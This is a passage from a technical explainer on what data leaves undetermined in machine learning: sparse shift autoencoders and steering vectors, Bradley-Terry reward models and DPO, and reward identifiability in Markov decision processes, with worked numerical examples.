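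The second stage uses sparsity to rule out mixtures. Suppose some pairs of texts differ only in formality, by *a*, some only in sentiment, by *b*, and some in both. The table compares the true coordinates with a mixed description that replaces formality with the sum of formality and sentiment.

| What differs | True description | Nonzero entries | Mixed description | Nonzero entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
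| Formality | (*a*, 0) | 1 | (*a*, 0) | 1 |
| Sentiment | (0, *b*) | 1 | (*b*, *b*) | 2 |
| Both | (*a*, *b*) | 2 | (*a* + *b*, *b*) | 2 |

If the three kinds of pair are equally common, the true description has 4/3 nonzero entries on average and the mixed one has 5/3, so choosing the sparser description gives the true one. In general, any mixing increases this average, and only reordering and rescaling leave it unchanged. The scale factors can be negative, so a learned vector for formality may make text casual.

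The guarantee depends on how the texts vary. If formality and sentiment always changed together, both descriptions would have two nonzero entries on every pair, so they would be equally sparse. If the two also changed by equal amounts, the wrong description would be sparser, because its mixed coordinate *a* − *b* would always be zero. The theorem rules out such equal changes by requiring the sizes of the changes to vary continuously. The concepts may still be correlated, as long as they don't always change together.

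The experiments used the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. The next table shows the mean correlation between learned coordinates and concept labels. A score of 1 is a perfect match up to order and scale. GemmaScope is an existing collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders. The linear probe had access to the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
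| Words that change language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words that change gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The advantage is largest for correlated concepts, where the theory predicts it should matter. On more natural text, the method still beats GemmaScope, but it falls well short of a perfect match and of the probe in two of the three cases. The biography score also varied a lot, with a reported spread of 0.21. Joshi and colleagues present their results as preliminary and don't claim their method is always better than ordinary sparse autoencoders.

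In the steering tests, a vector for changing English into French, learned from words for occupations, transferred well to words for household objects, while the vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. Another test counted pronouns in continuations of openings such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced..." The new method's gender vector shifted the text towards female pronouns at a coefficient of 1, while GemmaScope's needed a larger coefficient. But the theorem doesn't fix the length of each vector, so this comparison favours the new direction only if the two vectors had comparable lengths.

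### Changing a trait and saying where it is

A developer who wants politer replies can use either of two vectors that produce equally good text on the prompts that matter. The ambiguity that remains for sparse shift autoencoders is harmless here too, because the developer can try each vector, read the results, and adjust the sign and strength. The tests need to cover side effects, since two vectors that affect politeness equally may affect formality or language differently.

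A vector that changes how polite a model is may not be the direction along which the model stores politeness. In their position paper on causal claims, Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful intervention supports the conclusion that changing a layer's activations changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not the conclusion that the researcher has found *the* mechanism. Adding the vector can move activations to a place that later layers treat as polite, even if the model produces its own polite replies in a different way.

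Steering a model successfully doesn't reliably show that a method has separated the concepts. When Joshi and colleagues gave their autoencoder more coordinates than there were changing concepts, steering became more accurate, but the coordinates matched the concepts substantially less well. The larger autoencoder would therefore suit a developer who wants to steer the model, but a researcher who wants to know which concepts the model represents separately would do better with the smaller one.

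The same vector may also need new tests after the model is updated. If a steering vector contains a component that has no effect on the later layers, fine-tuning can change those layers so that it does. Two vectors that differ only in that component could then produce different text, even if they were interchangeable before the update.

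## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

Most reward models learn from judges' choices between two responses to the same prompt. The judges never give a score, so their choices don't fully determine the reward scale.

### What the comparisons determine

Developers usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate sports teams. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability that a judge prefers response *y* to response *y′* on prompt *x* as

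$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y')), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *r* is the reward. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 4 gives 98 percent.

Now add a prompt shift *c*(*x*) to every score. The gap becomes

$$(r(x,y) + c(x)) - (r(x,y') + c(x)) = r(x,y) - r(x,y'),$$

so no preference probability changes. The training loss doesn't change either. Lambert (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it as −log *σ* of the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. If one response scores 7 and a response to another prompt scores 3, the training gives no reason to think that the first is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and not reading its raw score as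 an absolute utility.

The size of a gap between two rewards is meaningful only because judges are inconsistent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula by assuming that each response has a fixed true value, that each judge adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, judges prefer the higher-valued response 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1. If the difference in biases instead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.62 gives the same percentage.

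Switching from the logistic assumption to the bell curve changes the ratios between gaps, which a change of unit would preserve. Choice rates of 73.1 and 98.2 percent correspond to gaps of 1 and 4 under the logistic assumption, but 0.62 and 2.10 under the bell curve, so the ratio falls from 4 to 3.4. In principle, data could show which assumption fits better. If A beats B and B beats C 73.1 percent of the time, A should beat C 88.1 percent of the time under the logistic assumption and 89.1 percent under the bell curve. But detecting that difference would take thousands of judgements of the same pairs, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that real datasets typically contain one judgement per pair.

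If judges always picked the better response, the comparisons would determine only the order of the scores. Any scores in the right order could then be scaled up without limit, and the loss would keep falling towards zero. Near-unanimous choices cause a milder version of this problem. When a choice rate rises from 73 to 74 percent, the gap between the two scores grows from 0.99 to 1.05, but when it rises from 98 to 99 percent, the gap grows from 3.9 to 4.6. Small errors in the choice rate produce large errors in the biggest gaps. Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses of fairly similar quality.

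A gap also measures how reliably judges agree, which may differ from how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Judges might prefer the corrected version almost every time in both cases, which would give both corrections the same gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement between judges only by shrinking the gap, so a gap near zero may mean that two responses are much alike or that judges disagree about which is better.

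### What different uses tolerate

| Use | Changes to the scores that leave the result the same |
| --- | --- |
| Picking the best response to a prompt | any increasing map, which may differ between prompts |
| Group-normalised training | a positive affine map, which may differ between prompts |
| Training with a KL penalty | prompt shifts, and one common scaling if the penalty weight scales with it |
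| Comparing average rewards on the same prompts | prompt shifts and one common scaling |
| Adding two reward models' scores to pick a response | prompt shifts in either score, and one common scaling of both |
| One cut-off for all prompts | one increasing map for all prompts, if the cut-off moves with it |

In *best-of-n sampling*, a system generates *n* responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, so only the ranking of those responses matters.

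Reinforcement learning depends on more of the scale. Developers usually train a language model *π* to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model before this stage of training. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where *β* is the penalty weight. To find the best *π*, define

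$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives *β* log *Z*(*x*) − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*). Only the second term depends on *π*, and it reaches its maximum of zero when *π* equals *π*\*, so *π*\* is the optimum.

A prompt shift leaves *π*\* unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and *Z*(*x*) by the same factor, which cancels. The shift makes no difference even if the network doesn't reach the optimum, because it adds the same constant to the objective for every possible *π*. Doubling both the rewards and the penalty weight also leaves *π*\* unchanged, since only *r*/*β* appears in it. A penalty weight of 0.1 may therefore constrain the network tightly with one reward model and loosely with another.

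An increasing map does change the result. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability and the penalty weight is 1. The table compares rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with rewards of 0, 1 and 4.

| Rewards | Probabilities after training with the penalty | Group-normalised advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 |

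Changing the rewards of three responses from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 4 keeps the same response best but raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.94. Changing the penalty weight cannot restore the original probabilities, because with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 the ratio of the top probability to the middle one equals the ratio of the middle to the bottom at any weight, and with 0, 1 and 4 these ratios are never equal.

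The last column shows what happens in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. If the rewards change to *a*(*x*)*r* + *b*(*x*), with *a*(*x*) positive, the subtraction removes *b*(*x*) and the division removes *a*(*x*). Other increasing maps can change the advantages. In the example, the middle response's advantage goes from zero to negative, so training discourages it.

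Dividing by the standard deviation provides this extra tolerance but discards information about which prompts matter most. If all the responses to one prompt are nearly equally good and one response to another prompt is dangerous, both groups end up with the same spread of advantages. Versions of the algorithm that skip the division keep this information but tolerate only prompt shifts.

To compare two systems by their average reward on the same prompts, one needs a common unit for all the prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all language models alike by average reward exactly when

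$$r_1(x,y) = a\, r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

Suppose an update gains 1 point on one prompt and loses 2 on another. The average reward falls, but it would rise if the rewards on the first prompt were three times as large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rewards on different prompts share a common unit only if judges are equally noisy on every prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards on a prompt doesn't affect the comparison between two systems that answer the same prompts, but the constants would not cancel if each system answered different prompts.

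Even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, the system with the higher average score may not be the one judges prefer more often. Munos, Valko and colleagues give an example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) with three responses that score 0, log 2 and log 9. A system that returns the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third of the time has an average score of 0.73. A system that always returns the middle response averages 0.69, but judges would prefer its response to the first system's in 50.5 percent of comparisons.

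The sum of two reward models' scores depends on the unit of each, just as a sum of probe scores does. A reward model's unit comes from how consistent its judges are. Suppose safety judges pick the safer of two responses 95 percent of the time, and helpfulness judges pick the other response 73 percent of the time. The score gaps are 2.94 and 1, so the safer response has the higher sum. If less careful safety judges picked it only 60 percent of the time, the safety gap would be 0.41 and the other response would have the higher sum.

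### Scores from different prompts

A developer may want to keep only responses that score above some cut-off, using the same cut-off for every prompt. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 1 and 2, and those to another score 3 and 4. A cut-off of 2.5 keeps only the responses to the second prompt. If 3 is added to both of the first prompt's scores, the scores fit the comparisons equally well, but the cut-off keeps all four responses.

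Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how much such shifts matter. With each of six open reward models, they selected the top-scoring 30 percent of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the selection fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33.

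The original scores therefore contained useful information about which prompts had good responses. Three of the reward models had learned from comparisons, which don't determine this information, and two of those three had the largest losses. A trained network's offsets are still not random, because they also depend on how the network generalises. But a developer who relies on them has to test them, because another network could predict the same choices with quite different offsets.

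A cut-off may also fail to carry over to new data. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent of those in the other half, but 46 to 60 percent of those in the related dataset HelpSteer2. Some of the increase may be because the responses in HelpSteer2 are better.

### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

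*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without training a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for *π*\* and solves for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO can therefore use the remaining term, the *implicit reward*, in place of *r* and adjust the language model until it predicts the judges' choices.

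The implicit reward is only one member of an equivalence class. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, log *Z* is 1.31, so the implicit rewards are −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. Rewards of 100, 101 and 102 would give the same implicit rewards. A negative implicit reward means that training made the response less likely than under the reference model, but the response may still be excellent. Comparing implicit rewards across prompts has the same problem as using one cut-off.

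*A-IPO* (2025) adds a term for how well a response matches the user's intent. It notes that comparisons do not determine the baseline for each prompt and intent, and sets this baseline to *β* log *Z*. It also notes that comparisons determine only the combined effect of the intent term and the change in the language model. A strong intent term with a small change in the model could therefore produce the same choices as a weak intent term with a large change.

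### Whether order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to find good responses and an increasing function of the true reward finds the same ones. They therefore propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, and using its output as the reward. The argument is correct for the uses they have in mind, which are sampling several responses and picking the best, and problems where a system can choose the best response to each prompt separately. It doesn't cover training with a KL penalty, as the change from 0.67 to 0.94 shows.

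Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the best model from ordinal data, which record only which response is better. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another writes better emails, but they are otherwise the same. One developer cares more about the medical advice and another more about the emails. Both developers agree on which medical answer and which email is better, so they produce identical datasets. Any algorithm must select the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them.

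The argument depends on the choice of models being limited. If one available model gave both better medical advice and better emails, the order of the responses would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that training involves trade-offs. During one DPO run, the average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27 percent of them ended with a higher loss than at the start.

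Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar result even for unlimited, error-free comparisons. They treat training as choosing which of a model's existing strategies to use for which queries, and assume far more queries than strategies. The following numbers fit one of their examples, in which a model must use the same strategy for three queries.

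| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cautious strategy has the highest total. If its scores were all 0.1 instead, every comparison would come out the same, but its total would be 0.3 and the direct strategy would be best. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any model and any algorithm, there is some objective on which the best achievable result is better than the algorithm's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

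They suggest that this explains why preference training can discourage backtracking, in which a model rechecks its reasoning. Backtracking helps on hard problems but looks wasteful when it wasn't needed. In their test on 50 questions, a Gemini model judging pairs of correct answers usually chose the one without backtracking. This fits the explanation, although human judges might choose differently.

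Sun and colleagues consider choices that one can make separately for each prompt. The impossibility results concern choosing one model, or a few strategies, for many prompts at once, so they don't contradict that work.

Judges' inconsistency could supply the missing information about gaps, but only if we know how inconsistency relates to the size of a gap. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a response with utility *u* beats one with utility *u′* with probability *u*/(*u* + *u′*). Setting *u* = *e*^*r* gives the same probabilities as before, so the comparisons can't determine whether to maximise *r* or its exponential. A prompt shift in *r* multiplies all of that prompt's utilities by a constant, so a developer who wants to maximise average *u* can't determine from the comparisons how much each prompt counts. Zhao and colleagues prove that learning can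 again go badly wrong in this case.

### Anchors and measures of strength

Several methods collect additional data to remove these ambiguities. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), judges can also reject the responses, and the reward is the log-odds that they would choose a response over rejecting. This fixes the zero for each prompt, so a score above zero means that the response is acceptable, whatever the prompt. However, judges may apply a stricter standard to easy questions than to hard ones.

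Sun and colleagues propose asking judges to compare responses to different prompts, because such responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes the judgements more reliable. Enough of these comparisons would also determine the prompts' offsets relative to one another, leaving only one unknown shift shared by all prompts. This would require judges to have a consistent view of whether, say, a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof.

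Ratings can fix the offsets too, because a loss that compares each score with a rating changes when the scores shift. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models with 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer ratings, with and without the part of the loss that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. Including it raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118. The models trained without it ranked responses within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1 percent against 75.3), so they would have scored higher on a benchmark of such rankings even though the responses they selected had lower ratings on average.

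A *Gaussian reward model* predicts both an average reward *r* and a standard deviation *s* for each response, so that it can distinguish a mediocre response from a divisive one. The probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The Bradley–Terry model gets its unit from a fixed amount of noise, but here the noise is also unknown. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every *r* and *s* by the same positive number changes no preference probability. Since each comparison involves only one prompt, this number can even differ between prompts.

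Their solution is to ask whether each response exceeds two quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and two responses each exceed the upper threshold 50 percent of the time, so both have an average reward of 1. If the first exceeds the lower threshold 84 percent of the time and the second 69 percent, their standard deviations are 1 and 2. In general, two thresholds determine the mean and standard deviation of the reward for every response.

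In the experiments, however, the threshold labels came from language models acting as judges or from other reward models. A reward model trained on comparisons has its own arbitrary offsets, which would carry over into labels based on its scores.

Other methods measure the strength of a preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses indirect signs such as how quickly a judge answers, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Because some judges are faster than others, the method ranks comparisons by strength only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one person. Knowing which gaps are larger can rule out rewards that order alone allows. For example, if a judge prefers the best response to the middle one more strongly than the middle one to the worst, the rewards can't be 0, 1 and 2. With enough such rankings, and under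 further assumptions, the rewards are determined up to a positive affine map. In simulations, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent as much data.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to get one response instead of another, and collected over 25,000 answers. Averaging rewards across prompts requires a common unit, which money provides. Each judgement took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. In a small experiment with models that differed on only three prompts, training on the stated amounts selected the judge's preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for DPO. In ordinary training, both methods favoured the better response about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 percent), but the payment method did better when the researchers weighted the pairs by the stated amounts (56.7 against 52.8 percent).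 Nobody actually paid, so the amounts may be unreliable.

They also cite the payments as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak, since the model assumes logistic noise in judgements of the same pair and doesn't require the gaps between different pairs to follow any particular distribution.

A few numerical judgements may be enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which the outcome stays within a constant factor of the best, and the number of judgements needed grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

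### When no reward fits the choices

All of this assumes that some reward explains the judges' choices. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80 percent of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle. Munos and colleagues show that combining three people's votes can produce a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent.

Training still returns a reward, but the reward depends on which responses the judges saw. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training minimises the KL divergence between the real and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If B makes up almost all of the sampled responses, nearly every informative comparison involves B, and A scores about 1.39 above B while C scores about 1.39 below it. If C makes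 up almost all of them instead, B scores about 1.39 above C and A about 1.39 below it. The highest-scoring response changes from A to B even though the judges' preferences are the same in both cases.

The two rewards order the responses differently, so no increasing map connects them, and the difference affects even best-of-n sampling. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly, some change in how often each response appears alters the gaps between rewards.

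How developers construct comparisons matters for the same reason. A common method samples several responses, labels the best one as chosen, and labels either the worst or a random one of the others as rejected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) argues that what a reward model learns from such data depends on which comparisons the data contain as well as on the quality of the chosen responses.

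Developers can also construct data that the Bradley–Terry model is certain to fit. Pukdee and colleagues show that it does so whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

up to a prompt shift, where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the two sources produce the response. This reward measures how typical a response is of the strong model compared with the weak one. If the strong model also writes longer answers, length alone can raise the score.

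Munos and colleagues avoid the dependence on sampling by training a model that takes two responses and predicts which one the judges prefer. This model can represent a cycle of preferences, but it gives no score to a single response, so developers can't use it to set a cut-off or compute an average reward.

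## Reward functions in tasks with many steps

A reward model for chatbots usually scores a whole response once. In many other tasks, such as steering a robot or playing a game, an agent receives a reward after every step, and its choices depend on the total. Large changes to the rewards for individual steps can cancel out in that total, so more kinds of change leave the agent's choices the same.

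The standard description of a task with many steps is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some *state* and picks an *action*. The environment then moves it to a next state with probabilities, called the *dynamics*, that depend on the state and action. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives a number for taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s′*. A *discount* *γ* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the total, or *return*, is the first reward plus *γ* times the second plus *γ*² times the third, and so on. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

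### Potential shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change the rewards without changing which policies are optimal. It gives every state a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, with zero for states where the task is over, and replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose a route leads from A to B and then to the end, with a discount of 0.9 and a potential of 10 at B only. The reward for the first step rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward for the second falls by 10. Because the loss comes one step later, discounting reduces it to 9, and the discounted total stays the same. On longer routes, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel in the same way. Skalse and colleagues show that the return from any state *s* falls by Φ(*s*), whatever the agent does next, so the differences in return between its options don't change.

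Now suppose that the step to B originally gives no reward, finishing from B gives 5, and the agent can also finish directly from A for 3. Going through B is better, since 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. After the shaping, the step to B gives 9 and finishing from B gives −5. An auditor who reads the rewards one step at a time would see a penalty for finishing and might expect the agent to avoid it. But the agent gains nothing by waiting at B, because the shaping also subtracts 1 for each step spent there, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10, the same amount it subtracts from finishing. A step's reward can therefore look like a penalty without affecting any choice. The auditor has to compare the actions available in the same state, counting the rewards that follow each one.

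A prompt shift is the one-step case of potential shaping, with the prompt as the state. In longer tasks, even adding a constant to every step's reward can change which choice is best. Suppose an agent at A can either finish immediately for a reward of 3, or move to B for no reward and then finish for 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing immediately is better, with a return of 3 rather than 2.7. Adding 1 to the reward of every step makes the route through B better, with a return of 4.6 rather than 4, because it has more steps. In a task that never ends, the same shift would not change which choices are best, because it amounts to shaping with a constant potential.

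### Outcomes that the agent cannot choose

Suppose a robot carries a tray of glasses across a room and drops it 10 percent of the time. The task ends either way. The table compares two reward functions.

| | Safe arrival | Dropped tray | Expected reward with 10 percent drops | Expected reward with 50 percent drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reward | 2 | −8 | 1 | −3 |
| Second reward | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

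The second function rewards breaking glasses, but it leads to the same behaviour as the first. The robot can only choose whether to cross, and if it drops the glass on 10 percent of crossings, crossing has an expected reward of 1 under both functions. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*. It can move reward between the possible next states in any way that preserves the expected reward of every action in every state. It can also set the rewards of impossible steps to any value.

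### What behaviour and comparisons fix

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. An expert who always acts optimally reveals surprisingly little. Skalse and colleagues prove that a new reward $R_2$ leads to the same optimal actions as the old one exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma \Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

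for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that were optimal before. Here Ψ(*s*) is the value of each state under the new reward. One can choose these values freely and then set the rewards so that the best actions reach them and all other actions fall short by any amount. Watching a driver who never makes a mistake therefore can't show whether the second-best manoeuvre is slightly slower or fatal.

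Even this limited conclusion requires assuming that the expert takes each optimal action some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, because it makes all actions optimal.

An expert who makes mistakes is more informative about the reward if the mistakes follow a known pattern. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, where *A* is zero for the best action and negative for the others, and *β* measures how consistent the expert is. If *β* is known, the ratio between two actions' frequencies gives the difference between their values of *A*, as with judges' choices in the Bradley–Terry model. This behaviour identifies the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution.

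Judges can also compare *trajectories*, which are complete runs, or fragments of them. In the noisy version, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves open about the reward |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal behaviour in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | potential shaping and redistribution |
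| Noisy comparisons of fragments | only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | the same, and positive scaling |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | the rewards of impossible steps, positive scaling and, in some tasks, any increasing map that keeps zero at zero |

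Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the most about the reward function because a fragment can stop anywhere. In the route example, a fragment that stops at B includes the gain of 9 from shaping but not the loss of 10, so the comparisons can detect the shaping. They also determine the zero of the reward scale, since a judge could compare a single step with a fragment of no steps, whose return is zero. It is hard to imagine asking people to make this comparison, and the theorem also assumes that the noise has exactly the right form. The table therefore gives the most that each kind of evidence could reveal.

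Skalse and colleagues arrange kinds of evidence about a reward and uses of a reward in a single partial order. One item comes before another if knowing the first is always enough to work out the second. Because optimal behaviour comes after almost everything else, it is poor evidence about the reward, but almost any other evidence is enough to compute it.

Some pairs of data sources can't be ranked by how much they narrow down the reward function. For example, redistribution changes the returns of complete runs but not a table of the expected return of each action in each state, while some shaping changes the table but not the returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always narrows down the reward function more than either source alone. However, they find that most sources have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

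### Why judges without noise can be less useful

Noiseless comparisons are the main exception to the rule that other evidence is enough to find an optimal policy. They show only the order of the outcomes, which doesn't determine average reward. This was the problem in the earlier choice between always returning response B and returning A or C with equal probability. An agent faces the same problem when one action always leads to a middling outcome and another leads to the best or the worst by chance. The problem doesn't arise in an environment without chance, because the agent can aim for the best run.

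Whether noiseless comparisons are enough to determine rewards up to positive scaling depends on the task, because the addition of rewards over time sometimes reveals their relative sizes. Skalse and colleagues describe a task with a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + *γ*, where *γ* is the discount factor. If *γ* is 0.9, taking the first action twice gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second once. If a judge rates these two fragments as equal, that determines the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their positive scale unknown.

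Training rarely finds an optimal policy, so developers may also want a learned reward to rank suboptimal policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Boltzmann-rational behaviour is therefore enough to recover the ranking, but optimal behaviour is not, except in special cases.

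### Moving a reward to a new environment

These guarantees hold only in the environment that produced the evidence. If the floor gets wet and the robot drops the tray half the time, crossing is worth −3 under the first reward and 5 under the second (last column of the tray table). If the first reward is the true one but the robot has learned the second, it will cross when it should stay where it is.

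Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result. Take any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any list of target values for the actions. Some redistributed reward is equivalent to the true one under the old dynamics and gives every action its target value wherever the new dynamics differ. For those actions, a reward that is perfectly adequate in training is unconstrained in the new environment. The proof only has to solve two linear equations for each action. For the tray, with *x* as the reward for safe arrival and *y* for a drop, they are

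$$0.9x + 0.1y = 1, \qquad 0.5x + 0.5y = L,$$

where *L* is the target. They have a solution for every *L*, because the two sets of probabilities differ.

The theorem holds however small the difference is, but smaller differences require more extreme rewards. If the drop rate rises only from 10 to 11 percent, crossing is worth 5 only if the reward is −39 for safe arrival and 361 for a drop. If all rewards had to lie between −10 and 10, crossing would be worth between about 0.88 and 1.1 in the new environment, whichever reward the robot had learned. A developer with good reason to limit the size of the rewards therefore has some protection against small changes, though the theorem includes no such limit.

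A change in the discount can cause similar trouble. With a potential of 1,000 at B, shaping adds 900 to the first step of the route and subtracts 1,000 from the second. These changes cancel at a discount of 0.9. At 0.91, they lower the return of the route through B by 10, so the agent finishes directly from A instead. Skalse and Abate prove that evidence unaffected by shaping can't guarantee even the right optimal policies under a different discount, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens.

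The theorem about new dynamics relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution cannot change it. Many researchers define rewards this way, but doing so makes an assumption about what the expert values. In the tray example, this definition would give crossing a reward of 1 on both wet and dry floors, although the true value on a wet floor is −3.

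Shaping can also still distort the value of an action when rewards depend only on states and actions. Suppose the robot has to sweep up after a drop, and we give the state with broken glass a potential of 10. Crossing the dry floor gains the average effect, 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, and sweeping up loses 10. On the dry floor, the gain and loss cancel on average. On the wet floor, the gain is still 0.9 but the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, so crossing looks 3.6 worse than it should.

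### Watching the expert in several environments

Evidence from a second environment can remove much of this ambiguity. If an expert's behaviour showed that crossing is worth 1 on the dry floor and −3 on the wet one, the two equations would have only one solution, a reward of 2 for safe arrival and −8 for a drop. An action with more possible outcomes would require evidence from more environments.

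In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates the task. They assume that rewards depend only on states and actions, and that the expert is noisily rational in a known way. Their method first cycles through every available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain.

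They prove that the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments then shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. For an environment outside the set, a second error can remain. It comes from parts of the reward that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments, so more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it.

In one experiment, researchers trained each method on 100 demonstrations in small random tasks with 20 states, then tested it on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss for two kinds of training set, each with ten environments.

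| Method | All environments about equally different | Some much more different than others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One environment only | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| All ten in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Active choice after a first cycling phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
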